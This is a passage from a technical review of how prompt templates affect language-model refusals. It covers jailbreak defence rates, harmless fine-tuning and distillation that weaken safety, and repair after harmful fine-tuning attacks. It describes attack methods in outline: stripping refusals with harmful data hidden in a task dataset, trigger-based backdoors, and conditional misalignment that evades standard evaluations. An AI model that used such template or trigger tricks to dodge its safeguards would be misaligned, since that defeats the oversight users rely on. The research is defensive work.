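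The gap alone can also mislead when choosing between methods. RealSafe-R1, an existing safety-trained version of the same 7B model, has a gap of 8.99 points, more than twice that of DeShortcut fine-tuning. Yet its defence rate is higher than DeShortcut's in both formats, at 96.68% in the template and 87.68% in plain format. However, it fails to help fully with 69% of the harmless requests.

### Jailbreaks in the canonical template

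If Leong and colleagues are right, a model that relies less on its template should also resist ordinary jailbreaks better. Liu and colleagues used 100 AdvBench requests to attack the 7B models with PAIR, the similar method TAP, and GCG, which optimises a suffix. DeShortcut fine-tuning raised the defence rate from 70% to 86% against PAIR, from 86% to 94% against TAP, and from 92% to 95% against GCG. With GRPO, the rate against GCG rose from 84% to 95%, and the rates against the other two attacks were already at least 96%.

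These gains match the prediction. The models were trained with both masking and contrast examples, but the contrast examples lowered defence in the ablations, so masking is the more likely cause. The team didn't run the attacks on a model trained with masking alone, and didn't repeat the patching experiment to see whether refusal still depended on the template.

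## Harmless fine-tuning and distillation under chat and plain formats

Developers often train chat models further on harmless data, such as mathematics problems or everyday instructions, and this can weaken the models' refusals of harmful requests. The format of the harmless data affects how much the refusals weaken, and in which formats. This effect also matters for format augmentation, because the data mix used to train refusals normally includes harmless examples.

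### Training and testing in different templates

In 2024, Lyu and colleagues studied the effect by fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 7B on GSM8K in five templates. Two were plain text. One was a minimal question-and-answer layout, and the other was the Alpaca wrapper, which puts an introductory sentence before the request and labels the request and response with headings. The other three used Llama's instruction markers around the question alone, around the Alpaca wrapper, or around the question preceded by Meta's safety prompt.

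The team tested each model with all five templates, on mathematics and on DirectHarm4, their own set of 400 direct requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation. The table shows the mean over three training runs for two of the templates.

| Training template | ASR, chat | Accuracy, chat | ASR, chat with safety prompt | Accuracy, chat with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.75% | 20.32% | 0.00% | 6.52% |
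| Minimal text | 7.83% | 31.94% | 0.42% | 23.76% |
| Alpaca text | 4.92% | 21.31% | 0.08% | 23.98% |
| Chat | 11.00% | 33.39% | 1.08% | 30.00% |
| Alpaca text in chat markers | 8.08% | 15.57% | 1.00% | 21.76% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.83% | 31.59% | 18.08% | 33.51% |

Fine-tuning in the chat template quadrupled the attack success rate in that template. Fine-tuning in minimal text raised it less, to 7.83%, and accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. The model trained in the Alpaca text looks even safer, but it had barely improved at mathematics in the chat template.

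In each of the three test templates with chat markers, the model trained in that same template had the highest ASR. But changing the template after training does not by itself protect the model. The model trained in the chat template had an ASR of 11.00% in that template and 20.50% with the Alpaca wrapper inside the chat markers. Training in the chat template also raised ASR in the minimal text layout, from 11.75% before fine-tuning to 34.08%. Training in the minimal text layout itself raised it to 40.08%.

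The pattern was weaker in Mistral 7B and reversed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. In Mistral 7B's ordinary chat template, the ASR rose from 50.00% to 77.25% after training in that template and to 72.25% after training in minimal text, so the plainer format reduced the increase only slightly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASR in the ordinary chat template was 22.75% after training in that template but 36.25% after training with the safety prompt.

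The most reliable mismatch was to leave the safety prompt out of training and add it at test time, which Lyu and colleagues call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" (PTST). On Llama 2, it gave an ASR of 1.08%, compared with 18.08% when the prompt was present both times, but accuracy was 3.5 points lower. On GPT-3.5, the ASR was 4.50% instead of 27.00%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training with one safety prompt and testing with a different one still weakened refusals noticeably. Adding the prompt to the original Llama 2 was enough to cut accuracy from 20.32% to 6.52%.

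In their conference poster, Lyu and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning may "overload" the model's behaviour in the training template. On this account, the mathematical skill carries over to a second template, where the model still processes the safety instructions as it did before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5's results show that this can't be the whole explanation.

PTST has also had mixed results on newer models. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on Dolly-15K instructions, replacing the human-written answers with GPT-4o's. Without any defence, the ASR rose 29.5 points on Qwen2.5-3B, 41.6 on Llama-3.1-8B and 33.8 on Gemma-3-12B. With PTST, it rose 37.6 points on Qwen and 11.2 on Llama, and fell 1.4 on Gemma. Adding ordinary refusal examples to the training data left the ASR on all three models between 1 and 5 points lower than before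 fine-tuning.

### Refusals in the same template as the mathematics

Lyu and colleagues had also tried adding refusals, combining GSM8K with 2,483 harmful requests paired with safe replies. They always put both kinds of example in the same template. Most of the harmful requests were single sentences asking directly for help with something harmful, much like those in DirectHarm4.

The team therefore built a second test, GSM-Danger, from 100 requests that begin like a GSM8K problem and end by asking for a social media post encouraging dangerous behaviour. The original model answered at most 4% of them harmfully. Each table cell gives the ASR without and then with the added refusals, from a single run.

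| Training template | Test template | DirectHarm4 | GSM-Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 11.00% → 0.25% | 22% → 14% |
| Chat | Alpaca text in chat markers | 20.50% → 3.50% | 52% → 28% |
| Alpaca text in chat markers | Alpaca text in chat markers | 46.42% → 1.25% | 41% → 13% |
| Chat with safety prompt | Chat with safety prompt | 15.75% → 2.50% | 38% → 12% |

The refusals worked on direct requests, even with a template absent from training. This is a modest test of a held-out format because the two templates in the second row share the same role markers. In the one same-template comparison where both figures are clear, accuracy went from 33.51% to 34.27% with the safety prompt.

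The refusal examples were much less effective on GSM-Danger. Fine-tuning had taught the model to give worked answers to texts that open like school problems, and no refusal example opened that way. A request's wording can therefore act as a format, just as its markers can. But all 100 prompts share one underlying request, so the test measures a single weakness, not how common such weaknesses are.

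### Three students distilled on Dolly

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about distillation. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to each possible next token. The students were Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, which could all refuse harmful requests beforehand, and each learned from a larger model of its own family. For a request x and Dolly's answer y, the loss was

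L = ½ · [−log q(y | x)] + ½ · KL(p ‖ q)

where q is the student, p the teacher, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two give identical probabilities. The team trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 on 11,435 Dolly examples for eight epochs. None of the data was safety data.

Each student was trained either in its canonical chat template or in what the study calls a non-chat template. The main text describes the non-chat template as raw text, but the printed example is the Alpaca wrapper, with its introductory sentence and headings. This wrapper contains none of the model's special tokens but still marks where the response should begin. "Plain wrapper" is a more accurate name, because the study also tests the bare request.

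The main tests used the canonical template regardless of the student's training format. Utility is the mean ROUGE-L score on four sets of instructions. ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer.

| Student | Training format | AdvBench ASR | JailbreakBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | HarmBench ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
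| Llama | None | 2.98% | 7.25% | 26.72% | 12.18% | 19.84 |
| Llama | Plain wrapper | 3.07% | 6.00% | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| Llama | Chat | 4.99% | 8.75% | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |
| Gemma | None | 0.00% | 1.50% | 16.04% | 11.56% | 22.35 |
| Gemma | Plain wrapper | 0.00% | 1.50% | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 |
| Gemma | Chat | 4.00% | 6.50% | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 |
| Qwen | None | 0.00% | 2.75% | 36.29% | 17.69% | 22.46 |
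| Qwen | Plain wrapper | 1.06% | 3.25% | 34.93% | 17.81% | 23.96 |
| Qwen | Chat | 5.87% | 11.00% | 40.99% | 30.81% | 28.95 |

Training in chat format gave a higher ASR than training in plain format in all twelve comparisons. The difference was largest for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where the ASR more than tripled after chat training and rose by about 3 points after plain training.

Small differences in the table are less reliable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly, changing only the random seed. After four epochs, the rate of harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench could be 73% or 82%, depending on the seed. Budathoki and colleagues averaged over two or three seeds, but these seem to cover repeated replies from one trained model, not repeated training. Chance could easily explain Llama's 3.5-point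 difference between formats on SORRY-Bench, but not Gemma's 32-point difference.

The effect also occurs without distillation. When the team fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on Dolly without a teacher, its SORRY-Bench ASR rose from 12.05% to 46.36% in chat format and to 12.58% in the plain wrapper. Some of the other results for ordinary fine-tuning are unusable. Several ASRs on AdvBench and JailbreakBench look like fractions in a column of percentages. Gemma-2-2B's SORRY-Bench ASR after plain fine-tuning is 28.71% in two tables and 17.80% in a third, and 28.71% is also one of Llama's figures.

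One distillation result also looks wrong. The main table lists Llama's HarmBench ASR after plain distillation as 29.81%. Repeating the experiment with two other distillation losses gave 12.56% and 12.50%, and ordinary fine-tuning in the plain wrapper gave 12.19%. The standard loss might explain the difference, but a faulty run or evaluation seems more likely, because the same plain-trained student has an ASR of only 17.50% when the boundary tokens are removed from the test template.

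One objection is that the plain-trained students stayed safe in the chat template because they had learned less that applied there. Budathoki and colleagues reply that the plain-distilled Llama had lower utility than a chat-fine-tuned one (24.75 against 29.10) but a higher HarmBench ASR (29.81% against 22.50%). This reply depends on the 29.81% figure, because with an ASR near 12.5% the plain-trained Llama would be both less changed and safer, as a sceptic would expect.

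The utility scores also need caution. Chat training raised Gemma's score from 18.36 to 28.57 on Dolly's own test questions but lowered it from 22.66 to 20.88 on Vicuna's open-ended ones. The other two students also scored lower on the Vicuna questions. Much of the gain on Dolly may come from copying the length and phrasing of its answers, which ROUGE-L rewards. Lyu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca, a similar dataset, cut its win rate from 82.92% to 26.53% on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. A developer who gives up Gemma's 6.55 points of utility for safer refusals may therefore lose little that users would miss.

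### Separating the teacher's template from the student's

In the main experiment, the teacher and student received each example in the same format. Budathoki and colleagues then tested the Llama and Gemma pairs with different formats for teacher and student. Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR was 16.90% when only the teacher used the chat template and 18.33% when only the student did, compared with 51.36% when both did. Llama's HarmBench ASR was 11.44%, 13.44% and 39.75% in the same three cases.

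Nearly all the damage appears only when the teacher and student both use chat format, so the combination matters far more than either template alone. The team concludes that the student's template is the main cause, but its effect is only slightly larger than the teacher's.

This is odd, because half the loss doesn't involve the teacher. A student in chat format still learns to reproduce Dolly's answers after its chat markers, whatever format the teacher receives. For Gemma-2-2B, ordinary fine-tuning on those answers in chat format alone raised the SORRY-Bench ASR to 53.18%. Matching a teacher that receives the plain wrapper must have limited the rise in the student's ASR.

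One possible reason is that the teacher had already been fine-tuned on this kind of data, as a table note in the study implies. If that happened in chat format, its predictions in the plain wrapper would have stayed closer to the original model's, and matching them would tend to limit how much the student changed. The study doesn't give utility scores for the mixed pairs, so it is unclear whether these students learned the task safely or hardly learned it at all.

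### Changes in the refusal direction

Budathoki and colleagues also measured how training changed each student's refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. After plain training, the cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.99 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.97 for Llama. After chat training, it was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama.

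A second measure, the projection gap, is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages along the model's own direction. Since that direction is by definition the line joining the two averages, the gap is simply the distance between them:

Δ = (μ − ν) · (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖ = ‖μ − ν‖

Chat training reduced the distance between the two groups from 368.78 to 175.60 in Gemma, from 118.45 to 83.21 in Qwen and from 20.38 to 18.48 in Llama, while plain training changed it by less than 7%. The spread within each group may also have shrunk, so a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean the groups are harder to tell apart.

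The harmless requests for this measurement came from Dolly, the dataset used for training. Chat training changes how a student processes Dolly requests in the chat template, and this alone would shift the average for harmless requests and so rotate the direction. Harmless requests from another source would have made a better comparison. The near-perfect similarity after plain training is easier to interpret. It suggests that plain training left the model's activations in the chat template almost unchanged, which would explain both the preserved refusals and the small gains in utility.

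A small intervention on 40 harmful requests gives some causal evidence. Removing the refusal direction from the chat-trained students raised the ASR from 25.0% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20.0% to 55.0% in Qwen, so these models still relied on a direction of this kind for their remaining refusals. Llama's ASR fell from 35.0% to 20.0%, but 9 of its 40 replies were repetitive or off-topic. The team also added the original direction to the plain-trained students, which cut the ASR to 5.0% in Llama and to zero in the others. They didn't add it to the chat-trained students, which would have tested whether the rotated direction caused the loss of safety. They also report no results on harmless requests, which a model can start refusing when such a direction is added.

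### Mixing the two formats

The mixing experiment comes closest to format augmentation. Budathoki and colleagues trained on the same Dolly examples, with 0%, 50%, 80% or 100% of them in the chat template and the rest in the plain wrapper. They again tested with the chat template.

| Share in chat format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, utility | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, utility |
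|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.18% | 14.25% | 23.63 | 27.36% | 29.81% | 24.75 |
| 50% | 38.94% | 16.88% | 29.60 | 28.18% | 23.06% | 28.62 |
| 80% | 44.39% | 18.50% | 30.24 | 29.85% | 24.50% | 28.74 |
| 100% | 51.36% | 19.56% | 30.18 | 30.86% | 39.75% | 29.03 |

According to the study, mixing the two formats never brings the ASR below the level of purely plain training. Llama's HarmBench results contradict this: the ASR is 23.06% when half the training data uses the chat format and 29.81% when none does. The claim would hold if the 29.81% in the table is a faulty measurement and the true rate is near 12.5%.

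The study also calls mixing a limited remedy, which understates its value to a developer who would otherwise use only chat format. Training on half chat and half plain data gave both students about nine tenths of the utility that full chat training added over plain training. It gave Gemma only about three fifths of the added ASR on SORRY-Bench, and Llama about a quarter. Going from 80% to 100% chat gave Gemma no extra utility and raised its ASR by 7 points. Utility levels off early while ASR keeps rising, so chat shares below 50% would have been worth testing.

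The benefit may come from less chat-format training rather than from the plain examples. A student with a 50% share is trained on each chat-format example as often as before, but on only half as many. Training on half the data in chat format alone might produce the same compromise. A shorter run might too, since the team found that chat training of Llama raised both utility and ASR sharply at the start. The study includes neither comparison.

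### When the test is also in the plain wrapper

Testing every student in the chat template favours plain training, because it misses any damage that plain training does in the plain format. Budathoki and colleagues checked this with a second set of tests. Each cell in the next table gives the SORRY-Bench ASR in the chat template, followed by the ASR in the plain wrapper.

| Student | Before distillation | After chat training | After plain training |
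|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 26.72% → 35.15% | 30.86% → 54.39% | 27.36% → 50.61% |
| Gemma | 16.04% → 19.92% | 51.36% → 71.51% | 19.18% → 40.99% |
| Qwen | 36.29% → 44.92% | 40.99% → 54.09% | 34.93% → 57.65% |

Plain training made all three students much less safe in the plain wrapper, most clearly Qwen. In the chat template, the plain-trained Qwen was slightly safer than the original, but in the wrapper it complied with 57.65% of the requests, more than the chat-trained version did. The gap between its compliance rates in the two formats grew from 9 points to 23. On SORRY-Bench, Llama and Gemma were less safe after chat training than after plain training, even in the wrapper.

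On HarmBench, the team also removed parts of the chat template. The columns go from the full template to the plain wrapper to the bare request.

| Student | Training format | Chat | No boundary tokens | No role markers | Plain wrapper | Bare request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 12.18% | 16.38% | 22.31% | 35.44% | 35.69% |
| Llama | Plain wrapper | 29.81% | 17.50% | 22.50% | 33.31% | 28.19% |
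| Llama | Chat | 39.75% | 25.75% | 24.75% | 42.56% | 39.81% |
| Gemma | None | 11.56% | 15.69% | 17.81% | 17.75% | 14.50% |
| Gemma | Plain wrapper | 14.25% | 19.00% | 22.94% | 34.81% | 16.06% |
| Gemma | Chat | 19.56% | 23.38% | 26.00% | 27.56% | 17.00% |
| Qwen | None | 17.69% | 32.44% | 48.75% | 33.94% | 32.13% |
| Qwen | Plain wrapper | 17.81% | 36.19% | 44.50% | 38.44% | 31.94% |
| Qwen | Chat | 30.81% | 38.44% | 45.75% | 38.56% | 32.75% |

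Plain training doubled Gemma's ASR in the plain wrapper, to 34.81%, but left it at 16.06% on the bare request, close to the original 14.50%. The training weakened refusals after the wrapper's particular arrangement of ordinary words, not in every prompt without special tokens. A developer who tested only the chat template and the bare request would have missed the change.

The results for the chat-trained Llama support the same conclusion. Deleting the boundary tokens or the role markers made the original Llama less safe but the chat-trained one safer, with its ASR falling from 39.75% to about 25%. Much of the harm was apparently tied to the exact canonical template, as the idea of overloading predicts. The original Qwen was less safe with a template missing its role markers than with no template at all, so the bare request isn't always the worst case.

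*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect with more serious misbehaviour: models trained on a mixture of misaligned and ordinary examples can behave perfectly on standard evaluations and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the training data. In the distillation experiment, the plain wrapper is such a cue, although the training data was harmless.

Budathoki and colleagues advise developers who put safety first to train in the plain format and deploy in the chat template, though they note that the robustness of this approach still needs to be verified. It suits a hosted service that controls the template. If the weights are open, anyone can prompt the model in the training format, which here is one of the best known in the field.

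### Where to put the refusals

Dolly contains no refusal data, so the mixing experiment measures how harmless examples weaken a model's existing refusals. Its results can't be used to predict what would happen if half of a refusal data mix were in chat format, because the refusals in that half would counteract this effect. When Lyu and colleagues put refusals and mathematics in the same template, the ASR on direct requests fell almost to zero.

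Two studies compare refusals that match the harmless data with refusals that don't. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, had a language model rewrite refusal examples in the format and style of the fine-tuning task. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on multiple-choice questions in an equal mixture of three prompting styles that weaken refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) on a set of harmful questions was 54% both with no refusals in the training data and with generic ones, but 4% with the rewritten ones. On a set of harmful instructions, generic refusals raised the ASR from 7.50% to 27.88%, while the rewritten ones reduced it to zero. Task accuracy stayed within about 3 points throughout.

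In most of the settings that Eiras and colleagues tried, the ASR stayed below 5% when just 1% of the data consisted of refusals rewritten to match the rest. However, these models usually refused more of the harmless questions in XSTest than models trained with generic refusals, though fewer than the original Llama 2, which refused 78%.

Xiao and colleagues used even fewer refusals, 50 for every 10,000 harmless examples. They fine-tuned models on requests that all asked for one style of output, such as a list, a poem or a legal document. After training on poems, the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests for poems rose 39.4 points with no refusals and 16.6 with generic ones, but fell 1.5 points when the refused requests also asked for poems. On Dolly, whose requests already vary, matching the refusals to the style of the training data improved on generic refusals by only about a point.

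Both studies varied the text of the request but not the special tokens around it. Xiao and colleagues found that the effect depended mainly on the meaning of the style instruction rather than on particular tokens acting as triggers. Role markers are such tokens, so the benefit of matching them may be larger or smaller.

Safety training on examples similar to later harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusals after that fine-tuning. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained a Llama 2 base model on either the 5,000 safety examples most similar to a later harmless task or the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca with a few refusals mixed in, the attack success rate (ASR) was 27.67% for the model trained on the most similar examples and 17.33% for the other. Without those refusals, the difference was smaller, at 44.67%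 against 39.67%.

The two findings concern different stages of training. Refusals learned earlier seem easier to overwrite when the later harmless data resembles them, but training refusals alongside the harmless data can correct the model on the inputs where it is drifting. Adding refusals at the later stage lowered the ASR more than choosing dissimilar data at the earlier one.

This suggests that when the data mixes formats, every format with harmless examples should also have refusals. Suppose a developer has 8,000 harmless examples in the canonical template and 2,000 in the plain wrapper, and adds 50 refusals. If all 50 are canonical, the 2,000 plain examples will weaken refusals in the wrapper, and only transfer from the canonical template can counter this. Such transfer failed in one run of the Vicuna experiment, where a mostly harmless mixture made the model much less safe under ChatML.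 Splitting the refusals in proportion would put 40 in the canonical template and 10 in the wrapper. Ten may be too few, so a minimum number for each format might work better than a fixed percentage.

Adding more refusals doesn't reliably make up for a poor match. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data during fine-tuning on GSM8K. A few examples from Aegis reduced the ASR considerably, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the examples covered too narrow a range of risks. With examples from BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share grew.

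Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage than fine-tuning it on the human-written answers to the same questions. The model's own replies therefore look like the safer choice in any format for harmless examples meant to balance the refusals rather than teach a new skill.

None of these experiments varies the format of the refusals and the format of the harmless data independently. Doing so would take four training runs, with each kind of example in either the canonical template or the plain wrapper. Each model would then be tested in both formats and in a third one absent from training. The run with canonical refusals and plain harmless examples would be especially informative. That model should refuse harmful requests reliably in the chat template, but it might have learned to refuse whenever it sees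 special tokens, which only tests with harmless requests in that template would reveal.

Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the templates during the original safety training, so that a model tolerates changes of template but pays more attention to safety instructions. Fine-tuning in a plain format preserves refusals in the chat template because the model behaves somewhat differently in the two formats. If varying the templates made refusal fully independent of format, harmless fine-tuning in one format might weaken it in all of them, and a developer could no longer protect refusals in the chat template by fine-tuning in another format.

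## Restoring refusals when the harmful template is unknown

Harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals by accident, but an attacker can also remove them on purpose by hiding harmful examples in a dataset that teaches something useful, such as writing database queries. A model trained on that dataset does the job well but also complies with harmful requests. The developer usually won't know which template the attacker used, and a repair that uses a different template may miss the damage. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and proposes a repair method called Routing-based On-Policy Distillation (ROPD).

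### Three templates, chosen separately

In the experiments, the attacker fine-tunes a model on ordinary task examples mixed with 1,500 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The tasks are writing SQL queries, summarising dialogues and turning instructions into shell commands. The models are Llama-2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B, all from 2024 or earlier.

Guo and colleagues use three templates: a minimal one, the model's native (canonical) chat template, and a custom one that the attacker designs. They store each example as a bare prompt and response and add a template only when they load the data, so they can damage a model in one template, repair it in another and test it in a third without changing the wording of any example. The defender may repair the model in the minimal or the canonical template. They also ran repairs in the custom template, as a best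 case that a real defender couldn't arrange.

The harmful prompts for the repair and the 700 held-out requests in the test also come from BeaverTails. The defender therefore knows what kind of request the attacker used, which a real defender might not. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), another study of repair, defenders know neither the attacker's method nor the data.

### Two teachers

ROPD trains the damaged model to match two teachers whose weights stay fixed. On harmful prompts, the teacher is the model from before the attack. On task prompts, it is a fixed copy of the damaged model, which has the skill the developer wants to keep. Each example's label, "task" or "harmful", determines which teacher applies.

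At each position t, let q be that teacher's probabilities for the next token and p the student's. Let K be the set of tokens that the teacher considers most likely (50 in the published recipe). The loss is

ℓₜ = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)] + q̄ log (q̄ / p̄), with the sum over tokens v in K

where q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student give to all other tokens. Training minimises the average of this loss over positions and examples. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's likeliest tokens, and the second keeps the rest of the probability at the right total without comparing every token in the vocabulary.

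Suppose K had only two tokens. On a harmful prompt, the original model gives a probability of 0.90 to a word that opens a refusal, 0.02 to "Sure" and 0.08 to all other tokens. The damaged model gives 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The loss is 0.90 × ln 9 + 0.02 × ln 0.025 + 0.08 × ln 0.8, or about 1.89, and it reaches zero only when the student's three probabilities equal the teacher's. On a task prompt, the student starts as a copy of its teacher, so the loss starts at zero and only discourages later changes.

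ROPD's name doesn't fit its published algorithm. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines on-policy distillation as teacher guidance on text that the student generates. ROPD's pseudocode trains on stored examples, and the student never generates text. The loss also differs from the top-k version in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the student's most likely tokens and swaps the roles of p and q.

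The main text doesn't specify which replies follow the harmful prompts during training. If they are BeaverTails' harmful replies, the original model would mostly be predicting how to continue a harmful answer that had already begun. In Any-Depth Alignment's prefill tests, models rarely refused at that point, so the useful signal would come mainly from the first few tokens of each reply.

### Repairs on three models

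Guo and colleagues compared ROPD with four other repair methods:

- Rollback, from Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, restores a small part of the fine-tuned weights.
- RESTA, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024), adds a "safety vector" to the weights.
- SSRD, from Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, trains the model until its internal representations of 50 harmful prompts resemble the original model's.
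- Soft-SFT fine-tunes the model with different weights on different tokens, so that safe behaviour extends beyond the first few words.

The table gives results for the SQL task after an attack in the canonical template. Each column is for one template, used in both the repair and the test. Each cell gives the share of SQL queries that exactly match the reference, then the ASR.

| Method | Llama-2, canonical | Llama-2, minimal | Qwen2.5, canonical | Qwen2.5, minimal | Gemma-2, canonical | Gemma-2, minimal |
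|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROPD | 0.626, 2.4% | 0.566, 28.3% | 0.696, 7.9% | 0.562, 22.6% | 0.689, 5.3% | 0.586, 11.6% |
| SSRD | 0.582, 3.1% | 0.481, 46.3% | 0.671, 12.1% | 0.386, 48.1% | 0.661, 5.3% | 0.121, 6.1% |
| Soft-SFT | 0.358, 6.3% | 0.000, 49.9% | 0.642, 30.3% | 0.442, 51.3% | 0.634, 28.7% | 0.006, 64.6% |
| RESTA | 0.600, 6.3% | 0.036, 53.1% | 0.694, 14.9% | 0.060, 66.4% | 0.686, 5.6% | 0.079, 45.7% |
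| Rollback | 0.588, 30.9% | 0.411, 28.9% | 0.685, 13.3% | 0.290, 23.1% | 0.676, 5.4% | 0.079, 41.7% |

Before any repair, the three models had ASRs of 62% to 63% and SQL scores of 0.61 to 0.70. RESTA most clearly needed the right template. It cut the ASR to 15% or less and preserved the SQL skill when the repair template matched the attack template, but otherwise the ASR was at least 45.7% and the skill almost disappeared. ROPD also did worse in the minimal template, but it kept most of the skill on all three models.

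The original models also refuse less often in the minimal template, so the table mixes the effect of a mismatch with that of a harder test. Other results for Llama-2 separate the two by keeping the repair and the test in the minimal template and changing only the attack's template. When the attack moved from the minimal to the canonical template, the ASR rose from 21.9% to 53.1% with RESTA, from 28.4% to 46.3% with SSRD and from 20.1% to 28.3% with ROPD. It stayed at about 50% with soft-SFT and fell from 37.7% to 28.9% with rollback. According to the abstract, the other defences lose more than 30% of their effectiveness when the templates don't match, but by this comparison only RESTA loses that much on Llama-2.

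Knowing the attacker's template doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. When the attack, repair and test on Llama-2 all used the custom template, the ASR was 65.0% before repair, 62.1% after RESTA, 87.0% after rollback and 0.4% after ROPD.

Using the damaged model as the task teacher did little harm on Llama-2. A clean teacher, trained on SQL alone, raised the SQL score from 0.607 to 0.692 and left the ASR slightly higher, at 25.3% instead of 20.1%. With no task teacher, the score was still 0.563, so most of the skill survived training on harmful prompts alone. The damaged teacher could be a problem if the attacker had hidden something in the task examples, such as queries with a security flaw, because ROPD would preserve the flaw as part of the skill.

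When Guo and colleagues repaired and tested the models in the canonical template, ROPD's ASR on the SQL task was between 2.1% and 11.1%, whichever template the attacker had used. The results for the other two tasks were similar. But a model can refuse harmful requests in the canonical template and still comply with them in the attacker's. After an attack in the minimal template, the unrepaired Llama-2 had an ASR of 62.7% in that template and only 26.6% in the canonical one, although its SQL score was almost the same in both. Some of the low ASRs after a mismatched repair therefore come from testing in a template where the attack had done less damage.

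The main text reports no result for the most realistic case, in which a model is attacked in the custom template, repaired in the canonical one and tested in the custom one. It also reports no test of over-refusal or general instruction following, so the SQL score is the only sign that a repaired model is still useful. A model that had learned to refuse everything except SQL requests would do well on both measures.

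### More data in the wrong template

One experiment tests whether a repair made in a different template restores refusals in the attacker's template. Guo and colleagues attacked Llama-2 in the canonical template, repaired it with ROPD in either the canonical or the minimal template, and tested both versions in the canonical one. They also varied the amount of repair data.

| Task examples | Harmful examples | ASR, canonical repair | ASR, minimal repair |
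|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 17.6% | 41.6% |
| 1,250 | 250 | 2.4% | 35.6% |
| 2,500 | 750 | 9.3% | 32.9% |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 26.0% |

In the minimal template, increasing the data from 512 to 6,500 examples lowered the ASR only from 41.6% to 26.0%. Repairing with 250 harmful examples in the attacker's template worked far better than repairing with 1,500 in the other template. The SQL score was above 0.6 with either repair in all but the smallest runs, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the difference.

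The ASR was still falling at the largest dataset size, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that more data can't make up for a mismatched template is a little too strong. Between 250 and 1,500 harmful examples, the ASR fell by 9.6 points, or about 3.7 points per doubling. At that rate, reaching 2.4% would take more than 100,000 harmful examples. This is a rough extrapolation from three runs, but it suggests that using the right template is much more efficient than adding data.

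The canonical repairs show how much single runs can vary. Tripling the harmful examples from 250 to 750 raised the ASR from 2.4% to 9.3%, a difference too large to be explained by the choice of 700 test requests alone. The largest drop in ASR, from 17.6% to 2.4%, came with slightly fewer harmful examples and many more task examples. The longer training may have helped, or the first run may have gone badly.

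Repairing a model in the minimal template sometimes also restores refusals in the canonical one. After an attack on Llama-2 in the minimal template, a repair in that template cut the attack success rate (ASR) in the canonical template from 26.6% to 2.4%. When the attack used the canonical template, a minimal-template repair with 1,500 examples left the canonical ASR at 35.6%. The repair seems to carry over to a second template when the damage there is a side effect of an attack in another template, but much less when the attacker trained the model in it directly.

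A hidden trigger within the request may be easier to counter. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, then trained them for ten epochs on a single refusal example without the trigger. On requests with the trigger, the ASR fell from 92.7% to 0.0% for Llama-3.1 8B, from 82.4% to 18.2% for Mistral 7B and from 92.7% to 10.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. Each final rate was below the model's ASR before the attack. Using more safety examples improved safety only slightly and lowered task performance.

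One likely reason for the difference is that the trigger was added to the request, so the attack and the repair could share the same role markers and assistant header. If refusal depends on those tokens, as Leong and colleagues argue, a refusal learned after the header would still apply when the trigger was present. Guo and colleagues changed the template itself, so the attack and the repair did not share those tokens.

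### Whether the original model's refusals depend on the template

ROPD relies on the premise that the original model's refusals are largely independent of the template, but Guo and colleagues' own measurements are evidence against it. The repaired Llama-2 in the table below was both attacked and repaired in the canonical template.

| Model | ASR, minimal | ASR, canonical | ASR, custom |
|---|---|---|---|
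| Llama-2, original | 18.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2, repaired | 19.7% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5, original | 29.6% | 9.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2, original | 6.7% | 2.4% | 49.9% |

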